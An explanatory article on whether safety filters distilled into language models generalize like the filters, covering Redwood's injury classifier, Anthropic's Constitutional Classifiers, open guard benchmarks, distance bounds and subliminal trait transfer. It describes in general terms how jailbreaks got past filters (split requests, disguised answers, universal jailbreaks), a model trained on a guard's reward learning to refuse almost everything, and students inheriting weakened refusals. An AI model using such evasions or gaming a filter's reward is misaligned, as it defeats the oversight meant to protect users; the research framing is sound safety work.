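# Does safety distilled into a model generalize like the filter it came from?

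## What does it mean to distill a safety filter into a model?

Large language models can produce dangerous or abusive text, and developers keep it from users in two main ways. They can run a safety filter, a separate component that checks a prompt, response or action at deployment and blocks or replaces anything it classifies as unsafe. Or they can train the model to behave safely without a filter, which is called internalized safety. Distillation uses a filter to produce internalized safety. The developer runs the model and filter together, trains a model to reproduce their combined behavior, and then removes the filter.

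Distilling a filter into a model is attractive because running one model costs less than running two. However, the distilled model may not behave like the filtered system on prompts that its training data did not cover. It can match that system closely on ten thousand ordinary prompts and still respond differently to a prompt that an attacker has worked on for a week.

### How a filter acts on a model

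A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product, which *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) writes out in the standard way:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

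A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a prompt, and a harmful answer may have a low probability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests moves probability from harmful answers to refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt written to undo that shift and make the model give a response its developers trained it not to give.

Filters usually check both the model's input and its output. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a prompt filter that checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and a response filter that checks the answer before it reaches the user. Each check requires a separate pass through a guard model, a language model trained to label text safe or unsafe. Qwen (2025), the team behind the open Qwen models, built a typical family of guard models called Qwen3Guard. One version checks finished text, and another scores each token as it appears so that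 an operator can stop a response partway through.

Any such filter makes two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, blocks something harmless; if that was an ordinary request, the user experiences over-refusal. A miss, or false negative, lets something harmful through. Most filters compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In the notation of *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), the filter rejects a response y when its score t(y) reaches a cutoff τ. Lowering τ catches more harm but causes more false alarms, and the operator can change τ without retraining anything.

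Qwen's own figures show how much that freedom matters. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which a strict mode counts as unsafe and a loose mode counts as safe. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score (a measure that falls with both false alarms and misses) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0 for loose. The model's weights are the same in all four cases, and the better mode changes because the people who labeled the two benchmarks had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

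### The filtered system in symbols

When the filter objects to a response, the system can block or resample. Blocking means that the user gets a fixed refusal. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, give a compact definition of this filtered system, meaning the model and its filter taken together, as the user meets them. The model draws y from p(y|x). The guard reads the pair (x, y) and gives a probability p(s|x, y), where s = 1 stands for safe and s = 0 for unsafe. The user receives a response r, which is either y or the refusal:

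p(r|x) = Σ over y of p(y|x) × [ p(s=1|x, y) if r = y, plus p(s=0|x, y) if r is the refusal ]

Suppose a model answers a prompt harmlessly 70% of the time and harmfully 30% of the time, and its guard passes 90% of the harmless answers and 10% of the harmful ones. The user then sees a harmless answer 63% of the time, a harmful one 3% of the time, and a refusal 34% of the time. That 34% includes the 7% of cases in which the guard blocks a harmless answer.

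Resampling means drawing again until the filter accepts an answer. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) write the result as g(y) ∝ a(y)b(y), where a(y) is the model's probability for y and b(y) is 1 if the filter accepts y and 0 if it does not. Rejected answers get zero probability, and accepted ones keep their relative probabilities. In the made-up case, the user gets a harmless answer about 95.5% of the time and a harmful one about 4.5%. The user never sees a refusal, but the harmful share goes up because each redraw can produce a harmful answer that the filter misses. Resampling is also slow when the model rarely produces an acceptable answer. If one answer in a hundred passes, the system needs a hundred draws on average.

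A model trained to copy a blocking system should learn when to refuse, while one trained to copy a resampling system should learn to give a different response.

### Distillation

Distillation is training one model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of another model or system, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credits Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. Hinton and his colleagues wanted to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into one small enough to serve to many users.

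Hinton and colleagues' main idea was to train the student on soft targets, which are the teacher's full probabilities over possible outputs, and not only on the teacher's chosen output. An image classifier that sees a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios carry information about how the teacher generalizes, which a single label leaves out. Because the probabilities are often close to zero, Hinton and colleagues raise the "temperature": they divide the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution and gives the small values more influence on training. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets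 at a temperature of 20.

The student learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its output distribution is from the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy. When the teacher is fixed, minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q as the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and swapping them can change its value.

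The direction of the KL divergence matters a lot for safety. Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs and penalizes the student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs and penalizes the student for producing outputs the teacher almost never would, such as a harmful answer that the filter would have stopped. Alfarra and colleagues also use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

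Each of these is an average over the prompts the developer trains on. Fidelity, a related but simpler quantity, is how often the student does what the teacher would do on the same input, whether or not the teacher is right.

Distilling a filter differs from the original distillation method in that the teacher combines two models, the filter and the model it protects. The student is often the protected model itself, trained to work without the filter.

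### Routes into the weights

The simplest method is to sample responses, keep those the filter approves, and fine-tune the model to predict them token by token. This doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, but *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) points out that training on sampled teacher tokens still approximates forward KL, with the samples standing in for the teacher's full distribution.

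This route yields few approved responses to harmful requests if the model usually complies with them, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *ThinkSafe*. One existing recipe draws five responses per prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five pass. If half of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, that prompt survives about 3% of the time, so the training set consists mostly of prompts the model already handled well. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the combined rate of harmful responses and over-refusals rose from 19.6% to 21.3% with this recipe. Lee and colleagues instead told the model, during sampling only, that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They then trained it on the approved answers without that instruction, and the combined rate fell to 4.5%.

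A developer with access to the guard's probabilities can use them directly in training. In the method of Alfarra and colleagues, the base model generates a response and the guard scores it. The probability of "safe" sets how strongly training pushes the student to repeat the response, and the probability of "unsafe" sets how strongly it pushes the student toward the refusal. Training therefore reflects whether the guard was 60% or 99% sure, a difference that a simple keep-or-discard rule would lose. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token.

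In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying given ones. The filter scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Qwen tried this on a 4-billion-parameter model, with the verdict of Qwen's own guard as the only reward. In the model's non-reasoning mode, the share of safe responses, as measured by a different guard, rose from 64.7% to 100%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A model can get top scores from the filter by refusing nearly everything, but the filtered system would have let the harmless answers through. When Qwen added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals, the model reached 98.1% safe responses and a refusal rate of 5.3%. According to Ball and Haupt, a model that learns only to avoid rejection also tends to drift toward responses just inside the filter's threshold, where the filter makes most of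 its mistakes.

Lee and colleagues tested all three methods on one model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose combined rate of harm and over-refusal started at 48.2%. Imitating approved responses lowered the rate to 29.7% in about 3 hours. On-policy distillation lowered it to 28.9% in 37 hours, and reinforcement learning on a guard's score lowered it to 37.0% in 21 hours. The guard that approved the training data and the one that judged harmfulness in the tests both came from the Llama Guard 3 line, so these figures partly measure agreement with the filter.

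Whichever loss the developer picks, they can train a small addition to the model and leave its original weights unchanged. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that the system places before the user's message; Alfarra and colleagues use 100 of them. Low-rank adapters are pairs of small matrices whose product adds a correction to the model's large ones. A steering vector is a learned direction added to the model's internal state as it runs. All three suit phones, which have limited capacity to run a second model. Alfarra and colleagues calculate that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model needs 2.1 billion arithmetic operations to generate a token, and 4.6 billion with a guard model running beside it.

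### Redwood's two-step plan

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave an early and unusually clear statement of the problem. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) described an attempt to modify a story-continuing language model so that it never describes anyone getting injured. The project also aimed to preserve quality, meaning that human readers shown a filtered and an unfiltered continuation should prefer the filtered one about half the time.

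In step 1, the team built a filter by training a classifier on contractors' labels of fan fiction continuations. The system redrew continuations until the classifier's estimate of injury fell below a threshold. Step 2 was to "distill the conservative policy into a single generator" with the same safety property, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward. The team wanted a single generator because running a generator and a classifier repeatedly might be too slow to compete. Shlegeris also expected step 2 to be far easier to measure than step 1, because checking an output against a classifier costs much less than asking a person.

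The team used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for an act that a powerful future system must never commit, where the check for that act is too slow to run every time. They wanted a fast classifier that errs on the side of caution, and then a model that has "internalized" that classifier.

The team did not carry out step 2 in its published work. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the project, confirmed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), that they had only filtered the generator's outputs and had not fine-tuned it. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler thought a fine-tuned generator might have made the better end product, given a narrower definition that counted only vividly described injuries. A classifier can pass an injury because it failed to understand the sentence, but a generator that understands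 so little would rarely write a vivid injury. If that is right, a filter and a model distilled from it can fail for different reasons, even when they fail equally often.

### Three properties that can come apart

"The same safety property" can mean at least three things. One is resistance to attack, which jailbreaks test. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that produce an unsafe response. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defense in use. A student may match its teacher on every standard jailbreak and still have weaknesses of its own that only an adaptive attack would find.

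A filter is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it scores as 80% likely to be unsafe are unsafe. A filter can be useful without being calibrated. Redwood's early threshold was a "10% chance of injury", but Shlegeris called the score "extremely uncalibrated" because the true chance was much lower. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that guard models tend to be overconfident, and a student that copied such a filter faithfully would be overconfident too.

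A distilled model may also face out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that its training data did not contain. Hinton and colleagues tested this in a small experiment by removing every example of the digit 3 from the data they used to train a student. The student then got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because a constant in its score for "3" was much too low. When the researchers raised the constant, choosing the amount on the test set itself, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned from its teacher what a 3 looks like, but not how readily to answer "3". However, the teacher had seen plenty of threes, and its soft targets for other digits contained some information about them. A file of approved responses contains much less of that kind of information.

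## How well does the filter itself generalize?

Researchers usually judge a distilled model by comparing it with its filter, but even a perfect copy would repeat the filter's errors. How often the filter errs depends heavily on the input. Redwood's classifier missed fewer than one injury in a thousand on ordinary stories, but a researcher with the right tools needed about 40 minutes to get a gruesome death past it.

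### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood measured its filter's reliability but never distilled the filter. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set the classifier to reject any continuation it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to add an injury. Contractors then labeled 100,033 new fan fiction examples. About 2.4% contained injuries, and the first version of the classifier missed 2 of those 2,447. The team estimated that filtering cut the share of injurious continuations from 2.4% to 0.003%.

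The second figure is based on those two misses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that this range is too narrow. The classifier also rejected 25.5% of harmless continuations. This mattered little here because the system could draw another, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be close to useless. Contractors preferred the filtered continuation 49.3% of the time, close to the project's target of 50%.

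The team then tried adversarial training, which means attacking a model and retraining it on the attacks that worked. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, at first by hand and later with software that suggested edits. They needed twice as long to fool the final classifier as the first one. The extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where every version missed two or three injuries.

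Later in 2022 the team published a follow-up saying its first announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but random sampling still found failures. The classifier also missed some clear injuries. The gruesome death that took 40 minutes to write scored 0.10%, low enough to pass even the very strict threshold. At a normal cutoff of 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation, although contractors had labeled most such rewrites injurious.

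The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks, without getting better at recognizing injuries. It also blamed its own choices, since the models were small, most of the attack examples were ambiguous, and it had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so it didn't treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails.

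### Filters trained from written rules

Redwood paid people to label every training example, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generates most of its examples from written rules. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other steps translate and rephrase this material, recast it in the style of known jailbreaks, and prompt a model to invent new attacks. The researchers also add a pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

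The developers train a prompt filter and a token-by-token response filter on data generated from a set of rules. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype against people. Some 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. Nobody found one that got answers to all ten test questions, which were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic.

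An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much more practical. It lowered the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, and those attacks included strategies absent from its training data. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, so that test and the low refusal rate describe different systems.

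Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude models on a sample of the participants' prompts. A model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and one with ordinary safety training did so about 14% of the time. Adding both classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had reworded the questions to get past the filter. Still, nearly all the protection on these prompts came from the filter, so a developer who wanted to remove it would have to get that protection into the model some other way.

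Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public challenge to jailbreak the system in February 2025. The 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects: an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

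### The successor, and what outsiders found

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that only someone who had seen the prompt would understand it. Both attacks exploited having one classifier read the prompt and another read only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each response together with its prompt.

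That change alone raised the filter's compute use by half, so they put a check that needs less compute in front of it. The check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal activity as the model writes. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier. In a month-long trial on live Claude traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates the added compute at about 1%. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% didn't come from the new design, since the first-generation system refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison.

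They measured resistance to attack by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Participants found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first-generation design and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. The improvement is plausible, but the counts are small. If the attempts were independent, a system no stronger than the first generation would have shown at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

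By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding them was getting harder, as AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended topics. AISI often found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful request through, and some filters cover only one subject. In early 2026, AISI announced what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

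Filters also fail after release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Anthropic maintained that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, but it retrained the classifier, and the government lifted the controls after 19 days.

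The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The developers already knew about this technique and had trained against it, so the 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block the next one. Redwood's retrained classifiers had the same problem.

Some of the false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic uses an adjustable "safety margin" that blocks many harmless requests because they are too close to harmful ones. When it launched Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic accepted many false alarms, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, which is less disruptive than an outright refusal.

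### Open guard models on new prompts

Few developers can test a filter for thousands of hours. Many use an open guard model and rely on its benchmark scores, which can be a poor guide to how it handles new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The new prompts mostly placed a harmful purpose in a professional setting, such as research or corporate security. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points, but it had scored just 56.2% on the public prompts.

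These figures reflect the mix of harmful and harmless prompts as well as how well each guard generalizes. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a guard that passes nearly everything would score much lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's overall results allow estimates of the scores on harmful prompts alone, but only as ranges, because the number of harmless new prompts each guard got right is unknown.

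| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard is real. LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point loss comes almost entirely from the absence of harmless prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Granite-Guardian was consistent but weak, missing about half of the harmful prompts regardless of their source.

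A guard may not need to block all of the new prompts. In one of Young's examples, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database, which could be the start of a fraud or an ordinary question. Young reports strong agreement among the annotators, but a developer with a different policy could reasonably label some of these prompts harmless. The guards may also have seen the public prompts during training, and Young's test can't distinguish that from a real difficulty with unfamiliar wording.

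*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) also found high miss rates in a broader comparison of three open guards on 13 datasets, weighted equally. Qwen3Guard-8B missed 46% of the inputs it should have flagged, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B missed 49%, and Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed 59%. False alarm rates ranged from 6% to 10%. Several of the datasets contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for someone else. A guard trained mainly on harmful content may never have learned to detect them.

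Many of these errors were avoidable. Faulkner and colleagues gave a larger model, GPT-5.4, ten labeled examples from other datasets and asked it whether each of the guard's decisions was correct. The Granite guard's decisions were correct 58% of the time, and GPT-5.4 judged them accurately 84% of the time.

A filter may also face an unfamiliar policy. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested filters on custom policies, some of which contradicted the filters' training. One policy allowed violent language in a game. WildGuard's F1 score was 0.832 on the usual safety benchmarks and 0.688 on the custom policies. Another filter, Aegis 2.0, barely changed, from 0.837 to 0.832. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on WildGuard's data, it scored 0.832 on the benchmarks and 0.845 on the custom policies. The training data alone therefore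 can't explain WildGuard's weakness, and two filters with the same benchmark score can generalize very differently.

### What a faithful student inherits

If a developer distilled Qwen3Guard's decisions into a model with perfect fidelity, that training would make the model object to about a third of Young's new harmful prompts. The model's earlier safety training might stop some of the rest, but the model would get a perfect score on a test of agreement with the guard either way. Calling the model "as good as the filter" describes its fidelity, and the model is only as safe as the filter is on the prompts users actually send.

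A blind spot in the filter can also do more harm in training than at deployment. At deployment, users see the harmful answers it misses only as often as the original model produces them. If the developer trains a student on approved answers, each missed answer becomes an example to copy, and in reinforcement learning it earns a full reward. For example, if the training prompts had included the disguise attacks that worked on the first Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that read only responses would have approved some of the disguised answers, and the student would have learned to give them.

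But the copy need not have exactly the same weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues trained one of their linear probes on the soft labels of a full classifier, which is a small case of distilling a filter. The probe resisted recorded jailbreaks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two made different enough mistakes that averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its access to the protected model's internal activity may have helped it detect things that a separate classifier could not. The comparison didn't include the probe's own teacher, so it doesn't show how many of the teacher's mistakes the probe inherited.

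A developer needs a judge other than the filter to find mistakes that the distilled model inherited from it. Shlegeris planned to grade the distilled generator with Redwood's own classifier, which would have passed the generator even if it wrote the gruesome death.

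## What does imitating the filtered system guarantee?

If a student closely matches the filtered system on a given prompt, its chance of answering harmfully can't be much higher than the system's. Alfarra and colleagues prove this for their own method, and the argument works for any student. But the guarantee applies to each prompt separately, while developers train the student to match the system on average over many prompts.

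### A bound for one prompt

As before, p(r|x) is the filtered system's probability of giving response r to prompt x. If q(r|x) is the student's, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ × Σ over r of |p(r|x) − q(r|x)|

Let φ be any function that scores each response between −1 and 1. The system's average score minus the student's is the sum of φ(r) × [p(r|x) − q(r|x)] over all responses r. Each term is at most |p(r|x) − q(r|x)| in absolute value, and these bounds add up to 2 × TV, so the two averages differ by at most 2 × TV.

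The limit is half as large for the probability of an unsafe response, where φ is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for all others. The student's probabilities and the system's each add up to 1, so if the student gives some responses more probability than the system does, it must give others less by the same total. That total is TV. In the worst case, all of the extra probability goes to unsafe responses, which makes them more likely by exactly TV.

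If the filtered system gives a harmful answer 3% of the time and the distance is 0.05, the student gives one at most 8% of the time, which is nearly three times the system's rate. If the system's rate were 0.5%, the same distance would allow 5.5%, which is eleven times the rate. The bound limits the difference between the two rates, not their ratio, so it allows the largest relative increase when the filter is best.

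Many developers train on KL divergence instead. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two measures:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Bounding the total variation distance through KL divergence gives a looser guarantee. Suppose the student gives harmful answers 8% of the time, compared with 3% for the filtered system, and its other responses become less likely in proportion. The true distance is 0.05. The KL divergence is about 0.022, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.105. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point this way, the KL divergence would have to be 0.0002 or less.

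### The average over prompts

Training lowers only the average of these distances. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training prompts disguise a dangerous request, for example as a translation exercise. The filtered system always refuses those 10. A student always gives them a harmful answer but copies the system perfectly on the other 9,990. Its distance from the system is 1 on the disguised prompts and 0 on the rest, so the average is only 0.001. An attacker who sends only disguised prompts still gets a harmful answer every time.

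More generally, if an attacker sends some type of prompt up to C times as often as it appears in the training data, the average distance on the attacker's prompts can be up to C times as large. Here C is 1,000, which raises the average from 0.001 to 1, the maximum. If a type of prompt never appears in training, the training average does not limit how the student handles it.

Random testing may not expose the problem either. A test of 1,000 new prompts drawn from the same mix has a 37% chance of containing no disguised prompts. The developer can add more disguised prompts to the training set, but attackers can then look for a disguise that is still rare.

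Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that distillation generally trains rare behaviors less than common ones, and that a small student may favor the common patterns further. They adjusted distilled GPT-2 models to give better answers to ethical questions. The measured quality of those answers improved by 5% to 9%, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by at most 1.6%. Two models can therefore predict text almost equally well on average and still differ in a behavior that matters for safety.

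### Judging an answer before it exists

An output filter reads the finished response, but the student has to choose its first token before any response exists, and that token often determines whether it will refuse. Alfarra and colleagues count the filter's wait for the full response as a drawback because it delays the first word the user sees, but the wait also gives the filter information that the student lacks.

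Suppose the guard would block 30% of the model's drafts for some prompt. The filtered system refuses exactly when the guard blocks the draft. A student that matches this system perfectly must also refuse 30% of the time, but without writing a draft first. It has to learn to predict from the prompt alone how often the guard would block its own drafts.

The student must also avoid bad drafts in the other 70% of cases. If it learned only the refusal rate and otherwise wrote as before, 30% of its remaining answers would still be bad, which is 21% of all its responses. To do better, it has to adjust each token according to where that token is likely to lead. Let V be the probability that the original model, continuing from a given piece of text, would finish with a response that the guard passes. Once an exact student has begun to answer, its probability for each next token is

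q(token) = p(token) × V(text with that token) / V(text so far)

where p is the original model's probability. The guard makes one judgment about a complete text, while the student needs a forecast at every step. The forecast is easy when a prompt openly asks for something harmful. It is much harder when the harm depends on a detail that would appear only in the last paragraph.

A filter that checks only the prompt doesn't have this advantage, because it reads the same text as the student. A student that reasons before answering could also write a private draft and check it, but that would use some of the computing power that distillation was meant to save.

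The missing draft also complicates training. Alfarra and colleagues use their theorem to derive a loss that is never lower than the total variation distance. This loss compares the student with the guard's verdict on one draft at a time, although the student never sees the draft. In the 30% example, suppose the guard is always certain and each particular harmless draft is very unlikely. An exact copy of the system then has a loss of about 0.91. A student that always refuses has a loss of 0.70, so minimizing the loss would produce a model that refuses every time.

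The researchers trained on a logarithmic version of the loss because it is easier to optimize. When the guard is always certain, this version is the same as cross-entropy, and an exact copy of the system minimizes it. But the minimum depends on how varied the system's responses are, so a developer can't tell from the loss alone how closely the student matches the system.

### How closely students match their teachers

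An exact copy may be hard to reach even when one is possible. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy teachers with the same architecture, so a student with its teacher's weights would have been an exact copy. Student and teacher chose the same label over 99% of the time when the network was small and the images were handwritten digits. With a larger network and 100 categories of image, they agreed on fewer than 80% of new images, even when the researchers added synthetic training images.

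More surprisingly, students disagreed with their teachers even on the images they had trained on. In a simplified experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then tried starting the student from the weights the teacher had before its own training, which made no difference. They also tried starting it from a blend of the teacher's final weights and random ones. This had little effect when the teacher's share was 25%, but at 37.5% agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The student therefore had enough capacity to match the teacher, but training from a distant starting point had led it to a worse solution.

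When the student is the protected model itself, it starts with the weights that produce most of the filtered system's behavior, so it should already agree with the system on the many prompts where the filter never steps in. It still has to learn what the filter adds, and a high overall agreement rate is weak evidence that it has. Good models agree on easy inputs whether or not one has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues found that students distilled from one teacher often agreed with a different teacher almost as much as that teacher's own students did.

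Later work found similar gaps. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students with the same architecture as their teachers never fully agreed with them on test data. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smaller models' average scores by up to 10%, but the students that did best in mathematics didn't reliably agree most with their teachers. Even successful students often produced different reasoning steps, although the researchers measured this by word overlap, which also counts harmless rewording as a difference.

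Two models can usually agree on the most likely token and still differ in the probabilities they assign to other tokens. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared two language-model students with their teacher. The student's top token matched the teacher's 94.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 93.8% of the time after on-policy distillation. But across the 20 most likely tokens, the fine-tuned student's probabilities were further from the teacher's than the distilled student's were. Such differences matter for safety because jailbreaks work by making unlikely answers more likely.

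### Traits that the training data do not show

A student can also pick up a trait that its training data don't appear to contain, which is called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Alex Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model that favored a particular animal produced training data, and the researchers removed every explicit reference to the animal. Students trained on the filtered data still came to favor that animal, even when the data were only lists of numbers.

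Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared starting weights. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is a small change that produced the trait. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJd. The part of that movement in the direction of d is proportional to the squared length of Jd, which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any task therefore tends to move the student toward the teacher's weights, and the student can acquire the trait as a result. The argument requires d to be small, which may be why shared starting weights didn't help in Stanton and colleagues' experiments, where the teachers had been trained from scratch.

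The effect can weaken safety training. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity to make it refuse less, then trained a student from the same model only on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. With the strongest alteration, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe responses to 92% of harmful test prompts and its student to 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student had acquired about 61% of the teacher's deterioration. Llama-2 students acquired almost none until the teacher was badly compromised, and then 25% to 32%. Each rate comes from only 100 test prompts, but the largest differences are far too big to be chance.

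Researchers disagree about whether the models must share starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because otherwise the same pattern in the data would not correspond to the same trait in both models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But Tang and colleagues did find transfer between models with different starting weights, and even between different architectures. It was usually much weaker when the students learned from number lists:

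| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in preference among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead, starting from the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include those of the animals' names, so the trait isn't really hidden. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed the names from the loss.

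Training on ordinary text can also transfer a disposition from one model family to another. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They then had both copies answer science questions and kept only the questions that both answered correctly. Granite students trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers avoided harm in 28% of test scenarios, compared with 52% for students trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers. But the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests, which is the behavior a filter is usually meant to instill.

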